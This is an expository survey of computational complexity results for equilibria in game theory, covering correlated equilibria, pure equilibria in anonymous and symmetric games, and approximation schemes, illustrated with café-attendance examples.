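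Bernhard von Stengel proved the result for polymatrix games. The linear program for anonymous games groups the opponents' choices that give a player the same payoff. This grouping saves little in a polymatrix game, where 99 opponents with two strategies each can produce 2⁹⁹ different payoff sums. The polynomial expectation property is therefore enough to find some correlated equilibrium but not the best one.

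### Games with exponentially many strategies

The 2008 theorem requires polynomial type, so it does not cover games where each player has exponentially many strategies. The standard example is an extensive-form game, in which players move in turn along a tree, possibly without seeing all the earlier moves. A strategy is a plan that fixes a move for every situation the player might face. If she might face 50 situations with two moves each, she has 2⁵⁰ strategies. The linear program for correlated equilibria then has exponentially many unknowns and exponentially many inequalities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew of no standard technique for such a program.

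One way around the problem is to use a different kind of equilibrium. In 2008 von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed that the intermediary reveal each recommended move only when the player reaches the situation where she needs it, which gives her less information on which to base a deviation. Wan Huang and von Stengel found a polynomial-time algorithm for this weaker notion. The algorithm had the same arithmetical flaw as the original ellipsoid algorithm, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed it too. The original notion, in which players hear their complete plans before play begins, is called normal-form correlated equilibrium in these games.

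In repeated play, a player's swap regret is what she could have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing each strategy she used with another. When all players have low swap regret, their record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium. In 2024, two teams found algorithms that keep swap regret low even with exponentially many strategies, which gives a PTAS for extensive-form games. But the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

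In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove that no learning method can do much better. In some extensive-form games, a learner needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee an average swap regret below a certain inverse polynomial in the game's size, even with unlimited computing power. This does not rule out an algorithm that computes an equilibrium from the game's description by other means.

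Three results from 2026 on such algorithms cover different classes of games and make different assumptions about the error and the length of the answer. In the table, d is the number of coordinates in a player's strategy.

| Class of games | Result for finding some correlated equilibrium | Condition on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, quadratic payoffs on a cube | PPAD-hard with error d⁻ᶜ for some constant c | Polynomially many combinations |
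| Multilinear payoffs on polytopes | PPAD-hard with exponentially small error | Polynomially many combinations |
| Extensive-form games with perfect recall | In PPAD, with no error | None |

### Correlated equilibria as sets of fixed points

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved the hardness results for the cube and for polytopes in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*. In the game on the cube, player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 a point y. Player 1 tries to minimize the squared distance from x to y, and player 2 the squared distance from y to f(x), where f is a given function from the cube to itself. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. Finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard.

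In a correlated equilibrium, player 1 may not know where y is when she hears her recommendation. With squared distances, her best choice is the average of the possible positions. Player 2 likewise chooses the average of the possible positions of f(x). Each point x that the intermediary might recommend to player 1 is therefore a weighted average of the values of f at points in this same set. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set. If f turns a square by 90 degrees about its centre, the four corners form a fixed set, although f moves all of them.

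To show that finding a fixed set is still hard, they replace f with a function that moves each point x a small fraction α of the way towards f(x). Suppose k points form a cycle under the new function. Each step has length at most α, so all the points lie within kα of one another. If f changes gradually, the displacements f(x) − x are nearly the same at all k points. The displacements must also add up to zero around the cycle, so each is close to zero, and every point is nearly a fixed point of f.

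When a fixed set is not a cycle, a single value of α is not enough. The proof therefore combines several copies of f with different values of α, so that at least one copy must yield an approximate fixed point. The number of copies grows only logarithmically with the number of points allowed. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied this argument after the team had studied fixed sets for most of a year.

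This result depends on the limit on the length of the answer. If we start at any point and apply f a thousand times, the thousand points form a fixed set with an error of at most 1/1,000, because most terms cancel. The problem becomes hard when the error must be small compared with the number of points. It remains hard, under randomized reductions, if the algorithm returns a fast program for sampling the points instead of a list.

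A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a cube or a pyramid. A payoff is multilinear if it is linear in each player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Quadratic payoffs are not multilinear, so the second proof encodes the squares in the polytope instead. It approximates the curve x² with straight segments, using a few extra coordinates and inequalities. Doubling the number of segments divides the error by four, so a short description can achieve exponentially small error. The proof needs only a constant number of players.

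If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, the same hardness holds with only polynomially small error. The conjecture is that finding approximately correct values for a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may be wrong. OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat the conjecture as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) also keeps it as an assumption.

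### Extensive-form games in PPAD

The strategies of an extensive-form game also form a polytope, but one with a tree-like structure, so the hardness result for general polytopes does not apply. In their November paper, Anagnostides and colleagues list the complexity of finding a correlated equilibrium in these games as open. That month, in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) gave an upper bound for any number of players, assuming perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did.

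Their method uses a Nash equilibrium to find a correlated one. It first finds a Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error, which is a problem in PPAD, and rewrites each player's strategy as a mixture of a few complete plans. If the players draw their plans independently, the result is almost a correlated equilibrium. But listing all the combinations of plans could take exponentially long, since a hundred players with only two plans each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The method therefore adds players one at a time. After each step, it discards some combinations and adjusts the weights of the rest so that every possible gain from disobeying stays the same.

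The last step removes the error. For any short list of combinations, a linear program finds the weights that minimize the largest gain from disobeying. All payoffs and chance probabilities are fractions with a limited number of digits, so this minimum is either zero or above a known threshold. The initial error was below the threshold, so the minimum must be zero and the program returns an exact correlated equilibrium. In a game with N possible endings, the equilibrium uses at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations, or 9,901 for a hundred endings.

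Because the problem is in PPAD, it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, but it could still be easier. Cheval and colleagues prove that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete when the number of combinations in the answer must stay within a particular limit, roughly the square of the game's size. In their proof, a coin that both players see decides whether they play a hard two-player game or a matching game, in which one player wants their labels to agree and the other wants them to differ. The matching game forces the labels to be unpredictable, which uses up nearly all the allowed combinations.

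For a hard game with ten strategies per player, their construction uses 8,192 labels. The matching game needs at least 8,192², or about 67.11 million, combinations, and the limit is about 67.26 million. This leaves so little room for correlation in the hard game that the players' separate probabilities there form a 0.04-approximate Nash equilibrium. An intermediary who may use more combinations could correlate the players' choices further, so the proof does not settle the problem without the limit. For the separate problem of finding the best equilibrium, Cheval and colleagues had already proved that deciding whether the total payoff can exceed a given threshold is PSPACE-hard. Florian Horn then proved that it is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

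### Whether succinctness is the right condition

Multilinear games on polytopes have short descriptions, and their expected payoffs are easy to compute because, when players mix independently, we can replace each mixture with its average strategy. But finding an accurate correlated equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard if the answer must be short. The games lack polynomial type, so we cannot simply drop that condition from the 2008 theorem. A short description makes it reasonable to look for a fast algorithm, since a computer can at least read the game, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

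A game can be easy without having polynomial type. Anagnostides and colleagues report an efficient algorithm for finite-horizon Markov games, in which a fixed number of players move through a series of states for a limited number of rounds. These games also have exponentially many strategies. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether a fast algorithm exists for circuit games, which have polynomial type but probably lack the polynomial expectation property.

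An anonymous game given by its short table meets all the conditions of the 2008 theorem. Its best correlated equilibrium can also be computed in time polynomial in the length of the table, for any number of strategies. A fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of anonymous games can be expected only when the number of strategies is small.

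## Pure equilibria and symmetric games, 2005 to 2013

With a fixed number of strategies, an anonymous game has only polynomially many histograms, so an algorithm can go through them one by one and find a pure equilibrium whenever the game has one. Pure equilibria are attractive for other reasons. Azrieli and Shmaya note in *Lipschitz Games* (2011) that people are reluctant to regard rational decisions as coin tosses, and Brandt and colleagues point out that a pure equilibrium usually takes much less space to write down than a mixed one.

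### Searching the histograms

Brandt and colleagues take each histogram k of all n players in turn and check whether some pure equilibrium has it. Call a strategy a acceptable to player p if at least one player chooses it in k and

uₚ(a, k − a) ≥ uₚ(b, k − a) for every strategy b,

where k − a is the histogram with one of the players who chose a removed. If p is among the players who choose a, she then has no reason to switch. A pure equilibrium with histogram k exists exactly when we can give every player an acceptable strategy and still have the right number of players on each.

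Suppose the four neighbours' tastes have changed. Staying at home is still worth 1/2 to each of them, and going to the café is now worth the following amounts.

| | No other goes | One other goes | Two others go | Three others go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dora | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 combinations of choices but only five histograms, since between zero and four people can go. Suppose two people go. If Ann is one of them, she finds one other guest, so going is worth 1 to her and is acceptable. If she is at home, going would mean finding two guests and would be worth 0, so staying is acceptable too. The same comparison for everyone gives this table.

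| People who go | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | Neither | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | Go | Go | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | Either | Either | Go | Go |
| 3 | Stay | Stay | Go | Either |
| 4 | Neither | Neither | Go | Neither |

With zero, one or four guests, somebody has no acceptable strategy. With three guests everybody has one, but Ann and Ben would both have to stay at home, and the histogram allows only one person at home. With two guests, Cleo and Dora must go, which leaves Ann and Ben at home. This is the game's only pure equilibrium. The other five ways of sending two people to the café have the same histogram, but none is an equilibrium.

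In a larger game, we can use Hall's theorem on matchings instead of trying out assignments. If every player has an acceptable strategy, a suitable assignment exists exactly when, for each set of strategies, the players who accept only strategies in that set don't outnumber its places. With three strategies, there are six sets to check, because the set of all three always has enough places. For a hundred players, the algorithm goes through 5,151 histograms and makes about 1.5 million tests of whether a strategy is acceptable to a player.

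In their 2006 report, Brandt and colleagues describe the same test as a flow through a network. Players with the same acceptable strategies form a group, and the algorithm sends each group's members to strategies they accept until every place is full. In the example, it sends two people from the "go" group to the café and two from the "either" group to their homes. The number of groups depends only on s, so the network stays small even with many players.

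### Four kinds of symmetry

Brandt and colleagues classify games by whether all players share one payoff function and whether a player's own action affects their payoff separately from the number of players choosing each action. In a self-symmetric game, all players always receive the same payoff, which depends only on how many of the n players choose each action. The table gives the complexity of finding a pure equilibrium, or of deciding whether one exists.

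| Class | Payoff functions | A payoff depends on | s fixed | s proportional to n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | May differ | Own strategy and opponents' histogram | TC⁰-complete | NP-complete |
| Self-anonymous | May differ | Histogram of all players | TC⁰-complete | NP-complete |
| Symmetric | Identical | Own strategy and opponents' histogram | In AC⁰ | NP-complete |
| Self-symmetric | Identical | Histogram of all players | In AC⁰ | PLS-complete |

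AC⁰ and TC⁰ are small classes of problems inside polynomial time. Circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve these problems, so a parallel computer can solve them very quickly. AC⁰ circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates, while TC⁰ circuits can also test whether more than a certain number of inputs are true. An AC⁰ circuit cannot compute whether most of its inputs are true, so the symmetric problems are strictly easier than the anonymous ones.

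The difference comes from having to count players with different tastes. To prove that anonymous games are TC⁰-hard, Brandt and colleagues turn a string of zeros and ones into a game with one player for each digit and one extra player of each kind. The game has a pure equilibrium only if the string contains exactly the required number of ones. Two payoff functions are enough. In a symmetric game, every rearrangement of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium, so the algorithm checks each strategy once per histogram instead of each player.

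Every symmetric game with two strategies has a pure equilibrium. If the strategies are staying home and going to the café, we can find one by starting with everyone at home and sending people to the café one at a time for as long as those at home would gain by going. When this stops, nobody at home wants to go. Nobody at the café wants to return either, because the last person to go gained by it and everyone there is in the same position. A symmetric game with three strategies may have no pure equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

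A self-anonymous game is no easier than an anonymous one. With two strategies, we can turn any anonymous game into a self-anonymous game with the same pure equilibria. Ann, for example, wants to go if at most one other person does. We can give her payoffs of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 when the total number of guests is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Whatever the others do, she chooses between two neighbouring totals, and she makes the same choice as before.

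When s grows in proportion to n, the short table becomes exponentially long, so Brandt and colleagues use a circuit to compute the payoffs instead. They prove NP-hardness for self-anonymous games by reducing from the problem of deciding whether any inputs make a given logical circuit's output true. For each input, the game has one strategy that stands for "true" and one for "false", and there is one spare strategy. If the players' choices set every input exactly once and make the output true, everyone gets 1 and nobody wants to switch. Otherwise, player 1 wants an even number of players on the spare strategy and player 2 wants an odd number. Whichever of them is dissatisfied can change the number by one by moving onto or off the spare strategy, so the game has a pure equilibrium only if some inputs make the output true.

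This hardness depends on how the game is described. Searching for a pure equilibrium takes time polynomial in the size of the short table for any s, because the table grows as fast as the number of histograms. As with finding correlated equilibria from the explicit table, the problem is easy only because the input is so long.

All players in a self-symmetric game receive the same payoff, so the game always has a pure equilibrium: any outcome where that payoff is highest. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution that no small change improves. A pure equilibrium is such a solution, because no player can raise the common payoff by changing only their own action. Players who take turns improving the common payoff will eventually reach an equilibrium, but Brandt and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially many steps when s grows with n.

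They also consider players who notice only whether the number of people on each strategy has reached certain thresholds. Suppose a hundred players have ten strategies each and care only about which strategies anyone else is using. Each player then distinguishes 1,023 cases, instead of about 3.9 × 10¹² if exact numbers mattered, so the game's table has about a million entries. With a fixed number of thresholds, the search for a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time even if s grows in proportion to log n.

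### Mixed equilibria of symmetric games

In 2005, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden published an algorithm that can find a mixed equilibrium to any precision in symmetric games with few strategies. It relies on Nash's theorem that a symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. The only unknowns are therefore the s probabilities in that mixed strategy, one for each pure strategy.

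The algorithm tries all 2ˢ − 1 possible supports, where a support is the set of strategies played with positive probability. For each strategy a, let Uₐ be a player's expected payoff from a when everybody else uses the unknown mixed strategy. Uₐ is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 in the unknown probabilities. All strategies in the support must have the same expected payoff, which gives equations, and no other strategy may have a higher one, which gives inequalities.

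Suppose going to the café is worth 1 to each of a hundred neighbours, or 0 if all of them go, and staying home is worth 1/2. If everyone goes with probability q, a neighbour who goes finds the other 99 there with probability q⁹⁹. Going and staying home are then equally good when 1 − q⁹⁹ = 1/2, so q is about 0.993. Having more players raises the degree of the equation, but there is still only one unknown.

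With more strategies there are several unknowns, and the algorithm uses James Renegar's 1992 method for solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. The running time is polynomial in nˢ, in the length of the payoffs and in the number of digits required. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden conclude that the running time is polynomial in the length of the short table if s is at most of order log n / log log n, which grows slowly, from about 3 for a hundred players to about 5 for a million.

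By contrast, finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete for symmetric games with a constant number of players and many strategies, because a construction from 1950 turns general two-player games into symmetric ones.

The method does not work for anonymous games, because players with different payoff functions may have to use different strategies. The three-player example by Brandt and colleagues has only one equilibrium, in which one player chooses differently from the other two. A game with a hundred players and two strategies therefore has a hundred unknown probabilities instead of one. Each player may go, stay or mix, so there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, combinations of supports. Even if we knew the right combination, solving the equations could take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

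Partial symmetry can still make equilibria easier to find. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows that finding an equilibrium that respects a game's symmetries is PPAD-complete in general, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of orbits, which are sets of strategies that the symmetries exchange. If every player has her own payoff function, however, the game may have no symmetries to use.

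### Pure equilibria when payoffs change gradually

The original café game has no pure equilibrium, and one person's arrival at the café can change another's payoff from 1 to 0. In a large market or a city, one person usually affects others' payoffs much less. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2007 that when each person's effect is small, an anonymous game has a pure equilibrium with a small error.

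The distance between two histograms is the sum of the absolute differences in their counts. If one opponent switches strategy, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the distance is 2. If payoffs change by at most λ per unit of distance, then by the theorem some combination of pure strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε of order s²λ, where s is the number of strategies, however many players there are. The bound in the proof is 4(2s² + 3s + 1)λ, or 60λ for two strategies. If a payoff rises evenly from 0 to 1 as a thousand opponents switch from one strategy to the other, λ is 1/2,000 and the error is at most 0.03. With a hundred opponents, the bound is a much less useful 0.3.

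The aim of the proof is to find a histogram that reproduces itself when everyone responds to it. Suppose there are 1,001 neighbours, one of whom is set aside until the end. Each of the others prefers going if at most 599 other people go, and prefers staying if 600 or more do. All 1,000 will go if they expect 599 others to go, but none will if they expect 600. No whole number reproduces itself, because everyone's best response switches at the same point.

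Daskalakis and Papadimitriou remove the jump by interpolation. Between 599 and 600, their response falls linearly from 1,000 to 0, so it equals the expected number at about 599.4. With more strategies, they similarly average the best responses at nearby histograms. The interpolated response is continuous, so for any s, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a point that equals its own interpolated response.

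The fixed point is an average of at most s sets of best responses, and they still have to turn it into one strategy for each player. In the example, the average gives a weight of about 0.6 to "everyone goes" and 0.4 to "everyone stays". We can start with all 1,000 neighbours at the café and send 400 of them home. Each of the 600 who remain has 599 companions and is content, and so are those at home. In general, a player who moves switches from her best response to one histogram to her best response to another at most 2s away, so she loses at most 4sλ.

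When players differ and have several strategies, the same player may be a candidate for more than one move, for example if she prefers road B at one nearby histogram and road C at another. Hall's theorem shows that we can choose separate groups of players for the moves, with each group's size rounded down to a whole number. The rounding shifts the final histogram by at most 2s², which is why the bound contains a square. The player who was set aside at the start then picks her best response, which hardly affects the others.

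An algorithm can find such an equilibrium by searching the histograms as before but accepting any strategy within ε of the best one, so it does not have to compute the fixed point. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou state that the search takes time linear in the length of the short table.

Matching pennies shows why the error cannot be far below λ. Two players each show heads or tails. One gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and the other gets 1 if they differ. A switch by one player changes the other's payoff by 1, so λ is 1/2. In each of the four pure combinations, one player could gain 1 by switching, so the smallest possible error is 2λ. Reducing the prize to 0.01 divides both λ and the error by 100. Adding players does not guarantee a smaller error. If player 1 wants an even number of people at the café, player 2 wants an odd number and nobody else cares, either player 1 or player 2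 can always gain the full prize by switching.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that the s² in the error could be replaced by s, and Azrieli and Shmaya proved it. They obtain an error of 2sδ, where δ is the largest change in a payoff when one opponent switches strategy. Since δ is at most 2λ, the error is at most 8λ for two strategies, instead of 60λ, and at most 40λ for ten, instead of 924λ.

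In their proof, players may divide themselves between strategies, and payoffs depend on the total share on each strategy. By Nash's theorem, this new game has an equilibrium. Suppose two players divide themselves between going and staying. Each is indifferent, so we can move one towards going and the other towards staying by the same amount until one of them is no longer divided. The totals do not change, so everyone else's payoffs stay the same. We repeat this until at most one divided player is left. For s strategies, the Shapley–Folkman theorem ensures that at most s − 1 are left, and assigning each of them to a single strategy changes the totals only a little. Azrieli and Shmaya credit Salim Rashid with the first result of this kind, from 1983.

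### Small influence without anonymity

Azrieli and Shmaya also study Lipschitz games, where each player has little influence on the others' payoffs but payoffs may depend on who plays which strategy. They prove that every such game has a pure equilibrium with error at most δ√(8n log(2sn)). We can compare this with their bound for anonymous games by taking two strategies and δ = 1/n.

| Players | Error in any Lipschitz game | Error in an anonymous one |
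|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.000004 |

The general proof follows Kalai's. Each player draws one pure strategy from her mixed equilibrium strategy. When each opponent has little influence on a player's payoff, that payoff is very likely to be close to its expected value, so the drawn strategies are probably an approximate equilibrium.

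The factor of √n is nearly unavoidable without anonymity. Azrieli and Shmaya show this with a game played on a square grid of lights. Half the players each control a switch that reverses every light in one row, and want the lights in their row on. The others each control a column in the same way and want its lights off. For some initial patterns, many columns have very unequal numbers of lights on and off whatever the row players do, so the column players can use their switches to leave more lights off than on across the grid. Some row then also has more lights off than on, and its player would gain by using her switch. For large n, this gives games with δ = 60/√n in which every pure combination has an error above 1/3.

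Anonymous games can have pure near-equilibria even when drawing actions from a mixed equilibrium fails to produce one. In one of Azrieli and Shmaya's examples, a town has a single restaurant that is pleasant only when close to half the population dines there. With 20,001 people, going is worth 1 if the number of other diners is within about 48 of 10,000, and 0.1 less for each person outside that range, down to a minimum of 0. Staying home is worth a little over 1/2, the average value of going if everyone else decided by tossing a coin.

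Everyone tossing a coin is then an equilibrium. But once the coins have landed, some players usually regret their choice. If the restaurant is pleasant, those at home wish they had gone, and if it is too full or too empty, the diners wish they had stayed home. The outcome is a pure equilibrium with error 1/4 only about 4 per cent of the time. The game still has a pure equilibrium in which everyone stays home, since nobody wants to dine alone.

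Anonymity also makes these equilibria easier to find. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) shows that computing them is PPAD-complete for Lipschitz games with short descriptions in general, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can find them in anonymous ones using network flow. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* adds that there is no obvious natural way to search for them, unlike in congestion games, where players can keep improving their own payoffs.

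### Reaching equilibrium by best replies

*Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games* (Babichenko, 2013) describes a process, based on players' best replies, that reaches an approximate equilibrium without a central algorithm. It applies to anonymous games with two strategies in which each player has little influence. With n players, the process takes at most cn log n steps, for some constant c. For a thousand players, log n is about 7, so this is at most about 7c steps per player.

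The process may later leave an approximate equilibrium, but rarely for long. In the long run, the players are at approximate equilibria for all but a fraction e^(−c′n) of the time, where c′ is another positive constant.

*Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* extends the result to games in which a player's payoff depends on her own choice and an aggregate of everyone's choices, such as firms' total output. The number of steps again grows only slightly faster than n, and this bound is tight.

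## The first approximation schemes for mixed equilibria, 2007 to 2008

When one person's choice can change another's payoff from 1 to 0, as it can at the café, an anonymous game may not have even an approximate pure equilibrium. An algorithm then has to find a probability for every player. In 2007 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for this problem in games with two strategies. They extended it to any fixed number of strategies in 2008, and in the same year Daskalakis found a faster method for two strategies.

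Anonymity shortens the payoff table, and these algorithms also use another of its consequences. A player needs to know only how likely each histogram of her opponents' actions is, not what each opponent will do, so two very different sets of mixed strategies can give her almost the same incentives.

### Comparing distributions of counts

Dora's three opponents go to the café with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the second opponent's probability changes from 1/3 to 1/4, the distribution of the number of people Dora will find there changes slightly.

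| | 0 go | 1 goes | 2 go | 3 go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24/96 | 44/96 | 24/96 | 4/96 |
| After | 27/96 | 45/96 | 21/96 | 3/96 |

The total variation distance between the two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is (3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/(2 × 96) = 4/96. Both rows add up to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss, and the distance equals either one. It is also the largest change in the probability of any event. Here the probability that at most one person goes changes by that amount, rising from 68/96 to 72/96.

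Let P and Q be the two distributions, and let u(r) be Dora's payoff from going when r others go. Her expected payoff changes by

Σᵣ u(r) × [Q(r) − P(r)].

Since u(r) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when u(r) is 1 for every count that has become more likely and 0 for the others, and it then equals the total variation distance. So for any such payoff function, the expected payoff changes by at most that distance. With Dora's payoffs, the value of going falls from 56/96 to 55.5/96, well below the bound of 4/96 on the change.

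Suppose we change the players' probabilities in an exact equilibrium so that the distribution of each player's opponents' choices moves by at most δ. The expected payoff of each strategy changes by at most δ, so a strategy that was a best response is still within 2δ of the best one. If no player starts using a strategy that she did not use before, the result is a well-supported 2δ-equilibrium.

In a general game, a player may care about each opponent separately, so we have to compare distributions over complete lists of choices. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go. Then half of them raise their probability of going to 0.55 and the others lower theirs to 0.45. The distance between the old and new distributions of the total is only about 0.002. But a complete list shows who went, and after the change almost certainly about 500 more people will go from the first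 half than from the second, so the distance between the distributions over complete lists is nearly 1.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also analyse general games in their 2008 paper. They restrict every player to probabilities on a grid, as Kearns, Littman and Singh had already proposed for graphical games. The players' rounding errors can add up, so the grid spacing must shrink in proportion to 1/n. For a hundred players, two strategies and an error of 0.1, the spacing is 1/4,000, which leaves about 10³⁶⁰ combinations to search. This is roughly the eleventh power of the length of the explicit table, so by the usual measure the method is only slightly slower than polynomial. In an anonymous game, the spacing need not depend on n.

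### Rounding without losing the distribution

The central lemma of the 2007 paper concerns n people who go independently with arbitrary probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. For any whole number k, we can replace each pᵢ with a multiple of 1/k that is within order 1/k of it, in such a way that the distribution of the number who go changes by at most a constant times 1/√k, whatever the value of n. The same bound holds if we leave out any one person, which we must do to check that person's incentives.

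Rounding each probability to the nearest multiple of 1/k does not achieve this. Suppose everyone goes with probability 1/n, so that one person goes on average. If n is more than 2k, the nearest multiple is 0, and after rounding nobody ever goes. Before rounding, the probability that nobody goes was (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The total variation distance is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as n grows. For someone who gets 1 from going if she has any company and 0 otherwise, the value of going falls from about 0.63 to 0. A finer grid helps only if k grows in proportion to n.

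The problem is that all the small errors have the same sign. With a hundred people and k = 10, we can instead raise ten of them to 1/10 and lower the other ninety to 0. This keeps the average at one person.

| Number who go | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1/100 | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| Everyone rounded to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten at 1/10, ninety at 0 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.194 | 0.057 | 0.013 |

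The distance between the first row and the last is about 0.027.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou chose a deterministic method over rounding each probability up or down at random, with odds that keep its average unchanged. Random rounding also preserves the average probability of every count, but any single rounding can still introduce errors. When there are many players, a count often has a probability of only about 1/n, so even tiny errors matter once they are added up over all the counts. The two researchers saw no way to control these errors unless k grew as a power of n.

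### Why careful rounding works

The proof compares the distributions before and after rounding with a third one that is easier to describe. For small probabilities, this is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare independent events and depends only on its mean. By a classical theorem, the distribution of the number who go is within Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ of the Poisson distribution with the same mean. This ratio is at most the largest pᵢ. If all the probabilities are small and rounding hardly changes their sum, both distributions are close to nearly the same Poisson distribution, and therefore to each other.

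To keep the sum nearly unchanged, the method carries remainders forward. Take k = 10 and five people with probabilities 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17. The first three lie between 0 and 0.1 and add up to 0.12, so one of them moves up to 0.1, the other two move down to 0, and we carry 0.02. The last two exceed 0.1 by a total of 0.09. Adding the carried 0.02 gives 0.11, so one of them moves up to 0.2, the other moves down to 0.1, and 0.01 remains. The sum changes from 0.41 to 0.40. However many people there are, it changes by at most 1/k.

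A Poisson distribution is a poor match for larger probabilities, because its variance always equals its mean. If a hundred people toss fair coins, the mean number who go is 50 but the variance is only 25. The proof therefore uses a translated Poisson distribution, in this case one with mean and variance 25 that we shift up by 25. By a theorem of Adrian Röllin, the distance from the true distribution is at most

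(√(Σpᵢ³(1 − pᵢ)) + 2) / Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This is 0.18 for a hundred fair coins and about 0.01 for ten thousand. The rounding now has to preserve the variance as well as the mean, so here the method does not carry remainders from one interval to the next. The mean can then fall by almost 1/k in each interval, but by less than about 1/2 in total, which hardly matters when the count has a large spread.

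If only a few people have medium-sized probabilities, the translated Poisson distribution is not accurate enough, but a simpler argument called a coupling works. We let each person use the same random number to decide before and after rounding. Her two decisions then differ with probability at most 1/k, so for m people the chance of any difference is at most m/k. The same arguments cover probabilities above 1/2 if we count the people who stay at home instead.

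The published proof sets the threshold between small and medium probabilities at k^(−1/4), and between few and many people at k^(3/4). For k = 10,000, the thresholds are a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 people. Each part of the argument then contributes an error of order k^(−1/4). Daskalakis and Papadimitriou state that a more delicate argument reduces the error to order 1/√k, but they do not write it out. For an error of 0.1, k must be of order 100 with the better bound and of order 10,000 with the weaker one.

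### From rounded mixtures to an algorithm

By Nash's theorem, the game has an exact equilibrium. Rounding its probabilities to multiples of 1/k changes each player's expected payoffs by order 1/√k. A small change to the rounding method ensures that no player uses a strategy she avoided in the exact equilibrium. So if k is of order 1/ε², the game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which every probability is a multiple of 1/k.

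The algorithm has to find it without being given the exact equilibrium. There are k + 1 multiples of 1/k between 0 and 1, and the algorithm treats each as a pure strategy. For example, "go with probability 3/10" becomes one option and "go with probability 4/10" becomes another. These options define a new game, which is also anonymous because a player cares only about how many of the others choose each option. Its payoffs are expected payoffs in the old game, which the algorithm computes by adding opponents one at a time.

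The algorithm can then search the histograms of the n players over the k + 1 options, as for pure equilibria. An option is acceptable to a player if every strategy to which it assigns positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of the best. The lemma guarantees that at least one histogram passes the test.

There are C(n + k, k) histograms, a number that grows as nᵏ for fixed k, and testing each one takes polynomial time. Since k is of order 1/ε², the running time is n to a power of order 1/ε², so the algorithm is a PTAS. The table gives the number of histograms for a hundred players, with the unknown constants set to 1 so that k is exactly 1/ε².

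| Error ε | Probabilities are multiples of | Histograms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | about 4.6 million |
| 0.25 | 1/16 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.1 | 1/100 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

A computer could complete the search only for the first row, and an error of 0.5 needs no algorithm, since everyone can toss a fair coin. At a billion histograms a second, the last row would take about 3 × 10⁴² years. Anonymity still shrinks the search greatly, because assigning one of 101 probabilities to each named player would give about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁰ combinations. But the result is a theoretical guarantee about how the running time grows, and nobody could use the algorithm for a game of this size.

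The guarantee still distinguishes anonymous games from polymatrix games. Even with two strategies per player, polymatrix games have no comparable scheme unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### More than two strategies

In 2007 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou thought their method already worked for three strategies, and they hoped to extend it further by dividing the space of mixed strategies into regions with different approximations. The proof they published in 2008 uses a different approach.

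With two strategies, the number of people who go also determines the number who stay, but with three, one count does not determine the other two. Suppose one opponent chooses between the café and the cinema, and another chooses between the café and staying at home. If exactly one of them is at the café, the rest of the histogram depends on which one it is. This problem would not arise if all the opponents used the same mixture, because everyone who was not at the café would then choose between the other two strategies with the same probabilities.

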